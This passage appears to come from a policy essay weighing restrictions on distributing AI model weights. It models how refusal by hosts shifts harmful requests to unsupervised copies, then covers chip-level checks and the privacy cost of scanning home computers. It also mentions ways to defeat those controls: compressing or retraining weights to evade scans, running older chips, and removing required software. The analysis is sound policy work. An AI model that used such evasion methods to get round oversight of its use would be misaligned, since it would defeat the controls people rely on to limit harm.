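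Reducing total use may still reduce harm, even if the remaining use is harder to see. Suppose people send a host 100 harmful requests, and the host blocks 30 and answers 70. If every host then refuses to serve the model, people might make 40 of those requests on unsupervised copies instead. All 40 would be answered, compared with 70 before.

If the host had been blocking 90 of the requests, only ten would have got through before. Moving 40 to unsupervised copies would then make the problem four times worse. In general, if a host blocks a share *c* of harmful requests and a share *m* moves elsewhere, refusal reduces the number answered only when

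m < 1 − c.

So Gomes's objection is weaker the less carefully hosts supervise their tools. For example, closing Hugging Face's mostly unmoderated image tools would remove very little supervision, though police might lose some records.

The best evidence on *m* is that booters that came back under new addresses had 80 to 90 percent less traffic, although some of their customers may have gone to other booters. The evidence from deepfake forums is less clear.

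The calculation weights all harmful requests equally, though some do more damage than others. The people who set up their own copy may be the most determined, and a few of them could do more damage than everyone who gave up. The calculation also leaves out harmless use. If 95 percent of a host's customers were doing nothing wrong, refusing them all would be a serious loss even if harm fell.

Tool restrictions are a separate answer to Gomes, because someone who moves from a cloud service to a home computer still faces the same bank, DNA supplier and patched server. When a harm depends on these, being unable to monitor the model's use matters less. But for a fake nude or written instructions, running the model at home can remove the last company that might have refused.

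Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially for extremely capable models, but mainly objects to restrictions that come with no supervised alternative. Governments could, for example, subsidize access to monitored cloud services so that ordinary users would have little reason to leave. The subsidy would not keep people who specifically want to avoid supervision.

Gomes prefers to let people download the weights but build checks into new chips. Old chips without the checks would stay in use for years, which Gomes thinks is acceptable because the Montreal Protocol also tolerated old equipment while new products met stricter rules. The comparison works better for very large operations than for the example agent, because eight old chips can run the whole model, while a few old air conditioners do little damage to the ozone layer.

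### The privacy cost of checking personal computers

To stop the hobbyist, or anyone who has moved to a home computer, a government would need to know what people run on their own machines. It could require software that searches for banned weights, or chips that report what they are doing. Anyone could defeat a simple search by compressing or retraining the model, because that changes the file. A better search would have to examine the programs people run, and perhaps what they type.

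Even an accurate search would flag many innocent people's computers. Suppose a country has 100 million computers and 10,000 of them run the banned model. A scanner that finds 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would produce 9,900 correct reports and about 100,000 false ones. Investigators would have to examine roughly ten innocent people's computers for each guilty person's.

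The legal position is uncertain even for cloud services. Ansari writes that monitoring individual requests is closer to monitoring people's communications than to financial reporting, and that privacy laws in different countries may not allow as much monitoring as enforcement would need. Searching a home computer would intrude more on privacy, since its owner may have chosen to run the model there to keep medical notes or legal documents away from companies.

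Gomes cites a warning by the researcher Jai Vipra that chip controls could let governments watch and shut down computing they find inconvenient. To reduce that risk, Gomes proposes that several independent parties approve any shutdown, that outsiders audit a record of every action, and that the rules expire unless lawmakers renew them. These safeguards would make an off-switch harder to abuse, but they wouldn't make the searches less intrusive.

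These controls would also burden the wrong people. A hobbyist would probably leave the required software running, but a criminal group could remove it or use an older computer, and a state could exempt its own machines.
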